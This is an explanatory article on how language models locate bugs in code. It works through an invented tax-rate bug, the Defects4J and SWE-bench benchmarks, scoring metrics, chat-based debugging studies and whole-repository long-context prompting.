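# Locating bugs across whole codebases with reasoning models

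## Failures, faults and the task of locating a bug

Fault localization is the part of debugging that involves finding the code that makes a program misbehave. Repair comes afterwards and is usually the smaller job; Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, calls the search the main part of debugging. Programmers have long searched by reading code, pausing programs midway and comparing runs that work with runs that do not. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and code to continue a given text, now do some of this work. A repository holds all the files of a software project and their history of changes. A model given a whole repository, or tools for searching one, can often identify the code that caused a failure even when the failure appeared several modules away, where a module is a file or group of files with one job.

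### Failure and fault

A failure is wrong behaviour that someone observes, such as a crash, a wrong value or a failing test. A fault is the defect in the code that causes the failure, which is what most people mean by "bug". *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) quotes IEEE Standard 610.12, which defines a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a program. The word "error" is less useful because different writers use it for the fault, the failure and the programmer's mistake.

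Zeller describes how a defect leads to a failure. A programmer writes a defect, and some input makes the program execute it. This leaves part of the program's state wrong, which Zeller calls an infection, and later computations copy and transform the wrong value until somebody can see it. The chain can stop early if the defective line never runs, runs under conditions in which it does no harm, or produces a wrong value that later code overwrites. If a failure does appear, the wrong value may have passed through a lot of code first.

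The following invented program, part of an online shop, has a fault of this kind.

```python
# config/loader.py
def load_config(settings):
    return Config(tax_rate=float(settings["tax_rate"]))  # settings file: 20

# pricing/totals.py
def add_tax(net, config):
    return net * (1 + config.tax_rate)                   # expects 0.20

# cart/checkout.py
def cart_total(items, config):
    net = sum(item.price for item in items)
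    return add_tax(net, config)

# invoice/render.py
def total_line(items, config):
    return f"Total: {cart_total(items, config):.2f}"
```

A customer buys goods for 100 and should pay 120.00, but the invoice shows 2100.00 because the pricing module multiplies 100 by 1 + 20. The failure appears in the invoice, although the invoice module is correct, and so is the cart module that passed it the number. The wrong value entered when the configuration loader supplied a tax rate of 20 to a pricing module that expects 0.20. The same code gives the right total for a customer who pays no tax, because a zero rate is 0 whether it is written as a percentage or a fraction.

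There are two reasonable repairs. The loader could divide the rate by 100, or the pricing module could do so before using it. Either change alone brings the total to 120.00, while making both brings it to 100.20. By Zeller's test, a defect causes a failure if the failure would not have occurred without it, and both candidates pass. *The landscape of software failure cause models*, a 2016 survey, defines a software fault as a minimal set of deviations from correct code, but this doesn't single out one candidate either, because there are two correct programs to deviate from. In practice, the choice depends on the rest of the repository. If a settings page reads the same object to print "20%", changing the loader breaks that page. If five other modules expect a fraction, changing the loader repairs them as well. The underlying invariant, a rule that the program is meant to obey at all times,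 is that the tax rate is a fraction, but as often happens, nobody wrote it down.

The same happens with real bugs. In one bug from Commons CSV, a Java library for reading tables, the failing test calls the parser, but the fault is in a class that holds configuration. The model tested in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) consistently overlooked that class. One symptom can also fit several faults. *CuraLoc* (Warrier, Sankaran and White, 2026) gives the example of a library that rejects a valid input after a helper function has transformed it and a validator has checked it. The user sees the same rejection whether the validator applied the wrong rule or the helper gave it the wrong value.

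### What the search starts from, and what counts as an answer

The search for a bug most often starts with a bug report. On GitHub, which hosts the code of many open-source projects, users file these reports as "issues". Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) observe in *BLAGENT* that bug reports typically describe the faulty behaviour and refer to parts of the program, such as function names. A report from the shop might read "invoice shows 2100.00 for goods costing 100, expected 120.00", which identifies the invoice but none of the code behind it.

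A failing test is more precise, and anyone can run it again. Coverage-based localization, which compares the lines that failing and passing tests execute, needs such tests. But a test that fills a cart and expects 120.00 refers only to the cart, and the loader is two modules away.

Some bug reports include a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program crashed. The shop does not crash, so it produces none. Even if `add_tax` had crashed on the strange rate, the trace would have listed the invoice, cart and pricing functions but not the loader, which had finished running at startup.

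Finally, the debugger may have only the code, with no report that anything is wrong. Then it also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell that a program's behaviour is wrong, such as a crash, a test or a specification. According to Zeller, a program without a formal specification can surprise us, but its behaviour can't be called an error.

A bug's location can be given as a file (`config/loader.py`), a function (`load_config`) or a line (its `return` statement). Many systems work down through these levels because the repositories are large. Those in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of Python tasks, average more than 11,000 functions and 168,000 statements, according to Al Mamun and Uddin. If a system picks the wrong file first, every later step can fail. In one case Al Mamun and Uddin describe, the repair system Agentless was given a report requesting that a form field in the web framework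 Django accept a function as its file path. Agentless picked files such as `serializer.py` and produced a patch (a set of edits to the code) that did not address the problem. It resolved the issue when given the right file.

Locating a bug by function doesn't suit some fixes, because a developer may need to change an import or a declaration outside any function. Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, point out that several function-level studies discard 26 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, because those tasks have no existing function or class to give as the answer. Their own system returns spans of lines. For a Django bug in which a check rejected a valid sort order, it returned lines 1750 to 1751 of `django/db/models/base.py`.

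### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only a few characters of code each. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, and instructions, source code, test output and the model's own notes all share that space. The codebases in the original SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, excluding tests (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, *SWE-bench*, 2023). At around ten tokens a line, that is over four million tokens. The largest window among the commercial models tested in that paper held 100,000 tokens.

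A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For the shop's bug, the model might write that 2100 is 21 times 100 and the code multiplies by one plus the rate, so the rate must have been 20, and it should next find where the rate was set.

There are two basic ways to run such a model. In a single-shot run, the user supplies all the code in advance and calls the model once, without tools. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it chooses an action such as opening a file, receives the result and chooses again. The harness is the program around the model that supplies the tools, carries out the actions and manages the context. Tamoyan and colleagues built a harness with four tools, for viewing a file, searching the repository's text, listing its directories and following imports from one file to another. It allows at most 20 turns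 and then requires an answer. Other harnesses provide fewer features, such as the one Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) used in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, which gives the model a command line and little else.

Results depend a good deal on the harness. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite with an early harness that simply retrieved files, and 28.3% with a more elaborate one. Tamoyan and colleagues found that, across five models and two harnesses, agents spent an average of 18.5 turns, or 48% of the interaction, locating the fault before writing a first patch.

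### Two collections of real bugs

Defects4J contains 854 usable bugs from 17 open-source Java projects, including a compiler, a mathematics library and several parsers. For each bug, it includes the program before and after the repair and at least one test that fails on the first version and passes on the second. Developers repaired each bug in a single commit (a recorded change to the code), and the collection's maintainers removed unrelated edits from that commit by hand. The repair must be in source code, so the shop's bug would not qualify if its developer had fixed it by typing 0.20 into the settings file.

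The lines the developer changed serve as the answer key. Ugare and Chandra split each developer's patch into hunks (separate blocks of changed lines) and counted a hunk as found if the model named a range of lines overlapping it. Where the developer only added code, the insertion point counted as the location. Their model received the failing test, the source files the test loads and the rest of the repository, but no error message or stack trace.

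SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 Python projects, selected from the 2,294 tasks in the original SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues built the original from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed changes, on GitHub. They kept a change if the project had accepted it and it resolved an issue, touched the test files and made at least one failing test pass. Some of the issues ask for new features and are not strictly bugs. OpenAI later had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three judging each task. It filtered out 68.3% of them, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests could reject a valid solution, and drew the 500 from the rest.

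For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. The task's data include the developers' patch, and localization researchers treat the files, functions or lines it edits as the correct locations. As Warrier and colleagues note, other correct repairs may change different code. If the shop's developer changed the loader, a model that names the pricing module scores zero, even if its reasoning is good. Another weakness of these benchmarks is that models have probably been trained on many of the public repositories.

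### Keeping score

Suppose that a model looks for four invented bugs and names three files for each, with its best guess first.

| Bug | Correct files | Files named, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoice total | `loader.py` | `loader.py`, `totals.py`, `checkout.py` |
| Lost login | `auth.py`, `session.py` | `auth.py`, `views.py`, `session.py` |
| Rejected date | `parser.py` | `lexer.py`, `parser.py`, `dates.py` |
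| Garbled export | `export.py`, `format.py` | `utils.py`, `format.py`, `cli.py` |

Accuracy@k is the share of bugs for which at least one of the model's first k guesses is a correct location. The first guess is right for the invoice and login bugs, so accuracy@1 is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall@k is the share of each bug's correct locations found in the first k guesses, averaged over all bugs. The login bug has two correct files and the first guess finds one of them, so recall@1 is (1 + ½ + 0 + 0) / 4, or 37.5%. Under a stricter measure, a bug counts as located only when the first k guesses include all of its correct locations.

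| Measure | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy@k (any correct file) | 50% | 100% |
| Recall@k | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| All correct files | 25% | 75% |

The same guesses therefore score anywhere from 75% to 100% at k = 3, depending on the scoring rule. Published results also vary with the rule. Ugare and Chandra scored one set of answers on 90 Defects4J bugs by both rules. Within its first five guesses, the model hit at least one hunk for 68.9% of the bugs and every hunk for 47.8%.

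The choice of rule matters more for smaller units of code. Tamoyan and colleagues found that only 71 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified required changes to two or more files, so the rules usually give the same result at file level. At the level of functions and classes, 119 of the 454 tasks that Warrier and colleagues used had more than one correct location. Their "Func@k" metric requires a system to find all of them, so even a perfect system could reach only 73.8% at k = 1. Their best result with GPT-5.2 was 59.3%, about four fifths of that maximum.

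Resolve rate instead measures the repair, as the share of bugs for which the final patch passes the hidden tests. If the model's patches for the invoice and the date pass and the other two fail, the resolve rate is 50%. SWE-bench runs the tests that failed before the developers' repair, plus others that already passed and must still pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) stresses that one failing test makes the whole attempt unsuccessful. A repair in an unexpected place can still count as resolved. A patch to the shop's pricing module passes if the hidden tests check only the invoice total, but it fails if one of them calls the loader and checks for 0.20.

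## How chat assistants debug pasted code

ChatGPT could not open a programmer's files when OpenAI released it in late 2022. Programmers who wanted help with a bug pasted some code into the chat window and asked what was wrong with it. In this workflow, the programmer does the fault localization, and the model explains or repairs the fragment they chose.

### The chat procedure

A person sees a failure, guesses which code is responsible and pastes it into the chat, usually with a sentence about the problem and any error message. The model replies with an explanation, a corrected version or a question. The person runs the program with the correction and reports the result. In every round, the model can use only the text of the conversation and what it learned in training.

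The first ChatGPT models could also take in only a little code at once. *Large Language Models in Fault Localisation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives limits of 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 8,192 for GPT-4, or about 400 and 800 lines at ten tokens a line. Similarly, *Exploring Interaction Patterns for Debugging* (2024) notes that code editors hold far more debugging information than anyone can send to a model in advance. The assistant therefore has to rely on the user's knowledge of the codebase.

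Suppose a programmer at the online shop sees the invoice for 2100.00 and pastes in only `total_line`, the function that prints it, with a note that the goods cost 100 and the total should be 120.00. The function correctly prints the result of `cart_total` with two decimals. The model has to guess what `cart_total` does, what `config` contains and how the shop adds tax. Since 2100 is 21 times 100, a good guess is that some code added 20 times the price instead of 20 percent of it, but this doesn't identify the file to change. The total would also be 2100.00 if the cart held 21 copies of the item and no tax was added, or if a stray delivery charge of 2000 was added to the 100 for the goods.

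The model may request `cart_total`. The programmer pastes it, finds that it calls `add_tax`, and pastes that too. From the line that multiplies by `1 + config.tax_rate`, the model can now infer that the rate was 20 and suggest dividing it by 100 there. The programmer makes the change, the invoice shows 120.00, and the conversation ends. Nobody has opened the loader, so if five other modules expect a fraction, they are still wrong, and the conversation contains no sign of this.

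Developers often leave out information that ChatGPT needs to solve their problem. *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee, 2025) reports a study of 433 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared in GitHub issues. The researchers checked each prompt for gaps, such as missing code, error logs or project details. They found gaps in 44.6% of the prompts from issues that were still open and 12.6% of those from closed issues. Missing context was the most common gap in both groups. One developer asked how to adapt a Python library without saying what the library did, and ChatGPT's answer used functions that do not exist. The researchers counted closed issues as successes, but some issues probably stay open because the bug is hard, which would also make it hard to describe.

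### ChatGPT on small, complete programs

A chat assistant can give a wrong answer because the conversation lacks a fact the model needs, or because the model reasons badly from sufficient information. Researchers can distinguish these causes by giving the same model more information or by giving the same text to a better model. They have done both with QuixBugs, a collection of 40 short Python programs with one bug each.

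In January 2023, Sobania, Hanna and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 40 buggy programs for *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT* (2023). They removed the programs' comments, some of which revealed the solution, and pasted each program under the question "Does this program have a bug? How to fix it?" They made four separate requests per program and checked the replies by hand. ChatGPT fixed 19 of the programs at least once, but only two all four times. Ten conventional repair tools had fixed seven of the same programs between them. ChatGPT's most common reply was a request for more information, and its second most common was that the program had no bug.

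One of the programs finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The arguments in the last line are in the wrong order. With inputs 4 and 5, `4 % 5` is 4, so the function keeps calling itself with the same numbers until Python stops it. ChatGPT first replied that the function appeared correct and that the problem was probably elsewhere in the code. When the researchers gave it the inputs and Python's error message, ChatGPT explained the endless recursion and wrote a working version.

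Sobania and colleagues then retried the 21 programs that ChatGPT had failed to fix. ChatGPT fixed three on the new first attempt, without a hint. The researchers gave it one such hint for each of the other 18, and it fixed nine, bringing the total to 31 of 40. The hints supplied missing context by giving a failing input and its expected result. They also made up for weak reasoning, since a careful reader could have found the loop in `gcd` without a hint by trying a few numbers.

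Later models needed less help. In *Can GPT-O1 Kill All Bugs?*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2024) put the same question about the same programs to newer OpenAI models. GPT-4o fixed 35 programs on its first reply, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fixed 38. After seeing the output of the failed tests, they had fixed 38 and 40 in total. The pasted code had therefore been enough in nearly every case, but the original ChatGPT had not made good use of it. The comparison is rough, because Sobania and colleagues rejected working rewrites that did not address the bug, whereas Hu and colleagues judged repairs by running tests. The newer models may also have been trained on solutions to QuixBugs, which dates from 2017. Most of the gain had already appeared with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

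*A Critical Review of Large Language Model on Software Engineering* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on 151 faulty Java programs from programming contests held in 2023, after ChatGPT's training data ended, to reduce the risk of memorized answers. ChatGPT fixed 109 of them, but the researchers allowed up to 35 separate attempts per bug, far more than most people would make in a chat. Of the remaining 42, ChatGPT fixed 25 when the prompt included information about the error, 18 when it included the text of the contest problem, and 10 when it included the exact lines containing the bug. None of these programs was longer than 500 tokens, so finding the faulty lines was probably easier than fixing them.

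### From a function to a class

Most of the projects in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, are far too long to paste. Wu and colleagues worked with six of them, whose average lengths ranged from about 6,700 to 64,500 lines. They gave ChatGPT only the function that contained the fault, so they had already done most of the localization themselves. They asked ChatGPT to list up to five suspicious lines, most suspicious first. In a follow-up message, they supplied a failing test and its error log.

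A later version of the experiment used whole classes, which are units of code that group related functions and data. Only 56 classes were short enough to fit. The table gives accuracy@1 for lines, calculated from the experiment's counts.

| Method | Function supplied (280 functions) | Class supplied (56 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, code only | 34% | 6% |
| GPT-4, with failing test and error log | 50% | 16% |
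| Coverage-based localization (Ochiai formula) | 26% | 16% |

When the code was a function, the extra message raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34% to 50%. Nearly all of the gain came from the error log, a few lines of program output that gave the model context it had lacked. Accuracy fell to 37% without the log, but only to 49% without the test's code.

GPT-4 did worse with a whole class than with a single function because it had more lines to choose from. Missing code can't account for the drop, since the faulty code was in the prompt both times. Coverage-based localization also did worse with classes, but GPT-4 lost its entire lead over that method. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two columns cover different sets of bugs, and 56 classes is a small sample. Still, a programmer in 2023 who pasted more code to avoid leaving something out could easily get a worse answer.

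Wu and colleagues also examined 12 bugs missed by GPT-4 but found by SmartFL, a tool that combines test runs with a probabilistic model. In seven of them, the program lacked some necessary logic, so the repair was to add code rather than correct a faulty line.

### Connecting the chat to a debugger

A debugger is a program that pauses another program and shows the values of its variables. *ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that connects a debugger to a chat model, so that the user doesn't have to copy everything by hand. When a program crashes or fails a check, the user can type "why?", and the tool sends GPT-4 the error and a stack trace that includes variable values and nearby code. GPT-4 can then run debugger commands and request the source of other functions before it answers. If the shop's programmer added a check that the total is 120.00,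 the program would stop there, and the model could print `config.tax_rate` and get 20 instead of having to guess what `config` contained.

Levin and colleagues tested the tool on 22 bugs in unpublished student programs, with ten runs for each setup. Their baseline prompt was a standard stack trace and a request for help, roughly what a person would paste into a chat. With the full tool and the question "why?", GPT-4 explained and fixed the bug in 57% of runs. This was nearly twice its rate when it received a more detailed stack trace but could not run commands. Much of the context it needed was therefore in the running program, outside the stack trace.

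Asking about the specific failure, such as "Why am I not getting 3?", raised the success rate to 67%, and one further message raised it to 85%. That message was the same for every bug and told the model to continue explaining its reasoning and provide a fix, without adding any new facts. Levin and colleagues suggest that reply length limits had cut the model's reasoning short, although the extra round also gave it another chance to run commands.

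ChatDBG was also tested on eight bugs in real C and C++ programs of 700 to 59,000 lines. Of its suggested fixes, 36% addressed the root cause and another 55% addressed only the immediate trigger of the crash. In one program, invalid input had corrupted a data structure and left a pointer empty. The model identified the pointer but usually recommended that the program ignore the problem instead of stopping with an error. In general, the farther a bug's cause lay from its visible effect, the harder the cause was for ChatDBG to find.

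### What still works in a chat, and what changed

Pasting code still works well when the program is short and the bug is in the pasted code. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 163 small Java programs and on faulty files from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real projects. An answer counted only if it named exactly the right set of lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a 68.7% chance of giving a correct answer at least once in ten attempts on the small programs, but only 5.8% on the Defects4J files. Adding the bug report raised the Defects4J figure to 23.9%. The scoring was strict and stronger models existed, but the same model did far worse on the Defects4J files than on the small programs, even though the researchers had already selected the faulty file.

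Reasoning models do better on some of these short programs. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same prompts about beginners' programs, which averaged about 35 lines. On 503 C++ programs from a university's internal network, which the models could not have trained on, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ranked the faulty line first in 57% of cases and GPT-4 in 38%. The gap was similar on a set of Java programs, but on a set of C programs it was only two percentage points (20% to 18%). Removing parts of the prompt, such as the description of the programmer as a novice, reduced GPT-4's accuracy but made little difference to o3's, which suggests that careful wording matters less than it once did.

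For a small error, the experiments support including the complete program, the error message, a failing input and its expected output in the prompt. Ehsani and colleagues also recommend short snippets and one topic per conversation, but their evidence for this is weak. Their statistical model was 62% accurate at predicting whether an issue was closed, and always answering "closed" would have been 61% accurate.

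Reporting back to the assistant helps for a few rounds at most. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) measured how much models gain from repeated attempts to debug their own code. GPT-4 gained almost nothing by the third attempt, while a much smaller model was still improving at the fifth. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes earlier work in which successful debugging typically ended within three rounds. After that, it makes more sense to check whether the conversation includes the right code than to request another fix.

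Two changes have altered the procedure for debugging larger programs. Models gained access to whole repositories, either in one long prompt or through tools for searching and opening files, so the person no longer has to guess which code to paste. Reasoning models also began to work through problems for much longer before replying; in the QuixBugs experiment, o1-preview averaged about 20 seconds. Finding the shop's bug requires both changes. A model with access to the repository can open the loader, but it still has to notice that the loader and the pricing module treat the tax rate inconsistently. A model that has only `total_line` can't check either of them, however long it reasons.

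## Reading the whole repository in one prompt

The most direct way to let a model see both the shop's loader and its pricing module is to put every file in the prompt. This became practical for large projects in 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a two-million-token context window.

### From files to a prompt

To prepare the text, a small program drops files unlikely to contain the fault, such as images and documentation, and orders the rest. It then writes each file's path above its contents, joins the files, and adds the bug report with instructions. The shop's four files would come to a few hundred tokens.

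The model has to find the relevant code by attention, the operation that lets a language model use earlier text when writing each new token. Attention scores every token in the prompt for its relevance to the current step, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. When the model works on `config.tax_rate` in the pricing module, a useful match is `tax_rate=` in the loader. In principle, attention can find that line equally well whether it is ten lines away or ten thousand.

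In practice, a large amount of other code can outweigh the match. Suppose one token scores 10 and n others score 0. The standard formula gives the matching token a weight of e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n), which is 69% if n is 10,000 and 2% if n is a million. This is why irrelevant code can do harm even when the relevant code is in the prompt. The figures don't predict accuracy, though, because real models make many such comparisons in many layers and can learn to score good matches much higher.

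### Fitting SWE-bench into two million tokens

In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to test whether a model that can see all the code still needs tools to search it. Only 21.2% of the tasks had a repository that fitted into two million tokens unmodified. After the researchers removed tests, non-Python files, comments and docstrings (descriptions written inside functions), 85.0% fitted. Most software is much smaller than these repositories. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of GitHub repositories have more than 100,000 lines of code.

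Repositories that were still too large went through a compression step. The model ranked files and folders by relevance, using the bug report and a listing of the folders but no code. Files it did not mention went to the end of the ranking in random order. The program then filled the context window with files, starting from the top of the ranking. This kept the files that needed changing 98.8% of the time.

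The compression step is a rough form of fault localization that relies on file names. A report of a wrong invoice total gives a model little reason to rank `config/loader.py` highly. The step would cut nothing from a project the size of the shop, but in one several times larger than the context window, it could cut the loader before the model had read any code.

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of using the resulting prompt. In DirectSolve, they prompted the model once to explain where the fault is likely to be, copy out the relevant code, reason about the repair and write a patch. In SelectSolve, the long-context model only lists files. The same model or another one then receives the first six in a second call and writes the patch.

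Both methods produced eight patches per bug. The system then ran existing tests and new tests written to reproduce the bug, and chose the most common patch by vote. The model therefore located the fault without tools, but the complete system ran code. The table compares DirectSolve's resolve rates with those of two established systems using the same models.

| Method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
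|---|---|---|
| DirectSolve | 38.0% | 50.8% |
| Agentless, adapted to Gemini | 32.0% | 47.8% |
| CodeAct | 18.8% | 46.4% |

Agentless follows a fixed sequence of localization, repair and testing, while CodeAct is an agent. Neither was built around Gemini 1.5 Pro. Agentless resolved only 11.0% with that model until the researchers fixed how it parsed the model's replies, so some of DirectSolve's lead may come from a better fit between prompt and model. CodeAct resolved 58.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 48.6% for SelectSolve when Gemini 1.5 Pro selected the files and Claude wrote the patch.

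File localization improved too. When each method could name six files, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one call per task made 75 errors over the 500 tasks, compared with 88 for Agentless's combination of prompting and text search. Combining the answers from eight calls per task reduced the errors to 62.

### Two bugs found in a long prompt

One printed example starts from a complaint that Django's `migrate` command, which updates a database, was supposed to report its progress as it ran, but during a long update nothing appeared until the end. The model began at `migrate.py`, found that the file called `flush()` to force the text onto the screen, and followed the call to the `OutputWrapper` class in `base.py`. It proposed adding a `flush` method there that passes the call on to the real output.

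The location and the repair make sense, but the explanation is wrong. The model attributed the bug to an internal buffer, which `OutputWrapper` doesn't have. The class inherits its `flush` method from Python's standard library, and that method does nothing, so the call never reached the real output.

The other example concerns the plotting library seaborn, whose legends showed wrong numbers for large values. The developers fixed this by changing `scales.py` and `utils.py`. The model listed both files, and Jiang and colleagues count both as correctly identified. But it listed `scales.py` first and `utils.py` eleventh, so a repair model given the first six files would not have received `utils.py`. `scales.py` was also the easier file to find, because the bug report linked to the suspicious lines in it.

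### What the prompt contributed

To find out which parts of DirectSolve mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 of the tasks. They left out the final testing and voting so that the results reflected the model's own patches.

| Version of DirectSolve | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 32% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 9% |
| Without copying out the relevant code | 28% |
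| Without a file index | 27% |
| With comments and docstrings left in | 27% |

The instruction to reason had by far the largest effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro was not a reasoning model, and without the instruction it had to go almost directly from a huge prompt to a patch. The other changes lowered the score by four or five bugs out of 100, which could be chance. Having the model copy out code still makes sense, because it puts the important lines next to the text the model is about to write, so the model doesn't have to find them again among a million other tokens.

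Removing comments and docstrings reduced the average repository from about 2 million tokens to 1.4 million. This appeared to raise the score by five points, but it may also remove information needed to find some bugs, a loss the benchmark may not capture. For example, if the shop's programmers had written down that the tax rate is a fraction, they would probably have done so in a comment, which this filter would delete.

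### Length and position

Jiang and colleagues also separated the effect of prompt length from that of missing code by putting the files that needed changing at the front of every prompt and adding other files behind them. As the prompt grew from 100,000 tokens to a million, the resolve rate fell by about a fifth, from 39% to 31%.

The position of the needed files also affected the results. In prompts of a million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro resolved 32% of the bugs when these files were at the front, 28% when they were scattered at random and 26% when they were at the end. This favours putting the most relevant files first, as the compression step does.

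Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*. They placed the code needed to answer a question at the start, middle or end of unrelated code. The table gives accuracy on 128,000-token prompts for which the models wrote their own answers.

| Model and language | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Java | 53% | 59% | 64% |
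| Llama 3.1 405B, COBOL | 40% | 47% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B-thinking, Java | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B-thinking, COBOL | 69% | 65% | 71% |

Neither result matches the pattern called "lost in the middle", in which models make best use of the beginning and end of a long text. The question may have come after the code, as it does in the benchmark Maharaj and colleagues extended. Code at the end would then have been closest to the question, which could explain the preference for the end. Position hardly affected Qwen3-30B-thinking, a reasoning model, but one model isn't enough to show that reasoning removes the problem. The best order for a prompt depends on the model, so anyone building such a system has to test it.

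### Two small models that failed with the right files

Raju and colleagues obtained much worse results from much shorter prompts. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and built prompts of 64,000 tokens. They selected most of the code with a text search and added any files that the developers had changed, so that the model always had what it needed. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B resolved 7% of the tasks and GPT-5-nano resolved none. Raju and colleagues conclude that repository-scale debugging in one long prompt exceeds the reasoning capacity of current models.

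This appears to contradict the 50.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Raju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and GPT-5-nano |
| Prompt length | up to the model's limit | 64,000 tokens |
| Form of the patch | old text and its replacement | diff with line numbers |
| Patches per bug | eight, with tests and a vote | one |
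| Resolve rate | 38.0% and 50.8% | 7% and 0% |

The extra attempts explain only a little of the difference, since without testing and voting Gemini 1.5 Pro still resolved 32% of a 100-task sample and Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 51%. Model strength probably explains more, because both models that failed were small. Prompting could also matter a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to reason, their system fell to 9%, close to Qwen's 7%.

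The form of the patch affects what the score can tell us about localization. A diff starts each block of changes with a header that counts lines. A correct diff for the shop's loader would be:

```diff
--- a/config/loader.py
+++ b/config/loader.py
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 # config/loader.py
 def load_config(settings):
-    return Config(tax_rate=float(settings["tax_rate"]))  # settings file: 20
+    return Config(tax_rate=float(settings["tax_rate"]) / 100)  # settings file: 20
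```

The third line gives the starting line and the number of lines in the block, before and after the change. If a model wrote 4 instead of 3, git, which applies the patch, would normally reject the patch as corrupt, and the bug would count as unresolved even though the file, function and repair were all correct. The search-and-replace format that Jiang and colleagues used avoids this because the model copies the old lines exactly and writes the new ones below, without counting lines.

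GPT-5-nano made this sort of mistake, for example, in a patch to the plotting library matplotlib. The patch's header listed 26 old lines and 37 new ones, more than the patch contained. Other patches were for files that did not exist in the repository, so the model had failed to locate the bug. Raju and colleagues don't report how many patches had each problem, so their resolve rates can't be converted into a localization score. Checking which files and functions the failed patches named would largely show whether the model had located the bugs.

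The same researchers also ran GPT-5-nano as an agent, and it resolved 31% of 100 tasks. The agent used a command line to edit files directly instead of writing a diff. It could also run the program and choose what to read, so the gain has several possible causes.

Most of the agents' runs stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and successful runs tended to be shorter than failed ones. Raju and colleagues infer that agents succeed by dividing a task into short steps, but they acknowledge that runs on hard bugs may be both longer and more likely to fail. Run length also depends on the harness. Jiang and colleagues report an average of 77,700 tokens for CodeAct on the same benchmark.

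The two experiments therefore don't conflict about finding bugs in long prompts. One shows that strong models can often do this with a suitable prompt, while the other shows that small models often can't produce a usable patch even when given the right files.

### LongCodeBench

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested more models at more prompt lengths. One part of the benchmark has 600 bugs from Python projects, 100 at each of six lengths from 32,000 tokens to a million. Each prompt contains the files the developers changed, padded with random files from the same repository. The other part has 443 multiple-choice questions about how a repository works, taken from discussions on GitHub. The researchers discarded questions that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code.

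| Model and task | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, bugs resolved | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, bugs resolved | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1, bugs resolved | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 75% | 71% | 72% | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1, questions | 73% | 74% | 78% | 72% | 79% | 80% |

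GPT-4.1 answered 80% of the questions about the longest repositories but resolved 2% of the bugs. Rando and colleagues suggest that newer models are becoming specialized. The answer format may be a simpler explanation, because the model also had to write a diff that git could apply. If GPT-4.1 had trouble keeping track of the code, it should have done better with short prompts than with long ones, but it failed almost equally at every length.

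Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write diffs at every length, so a bad format can't explain their decline. However, the bugs and repositories also differed between columns, along with the length. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate held steady up to 256,000 tokens, then fell by more than two thirds by one million. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell less, from 39% to 31%, but the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Pro always put the needed files at the front.

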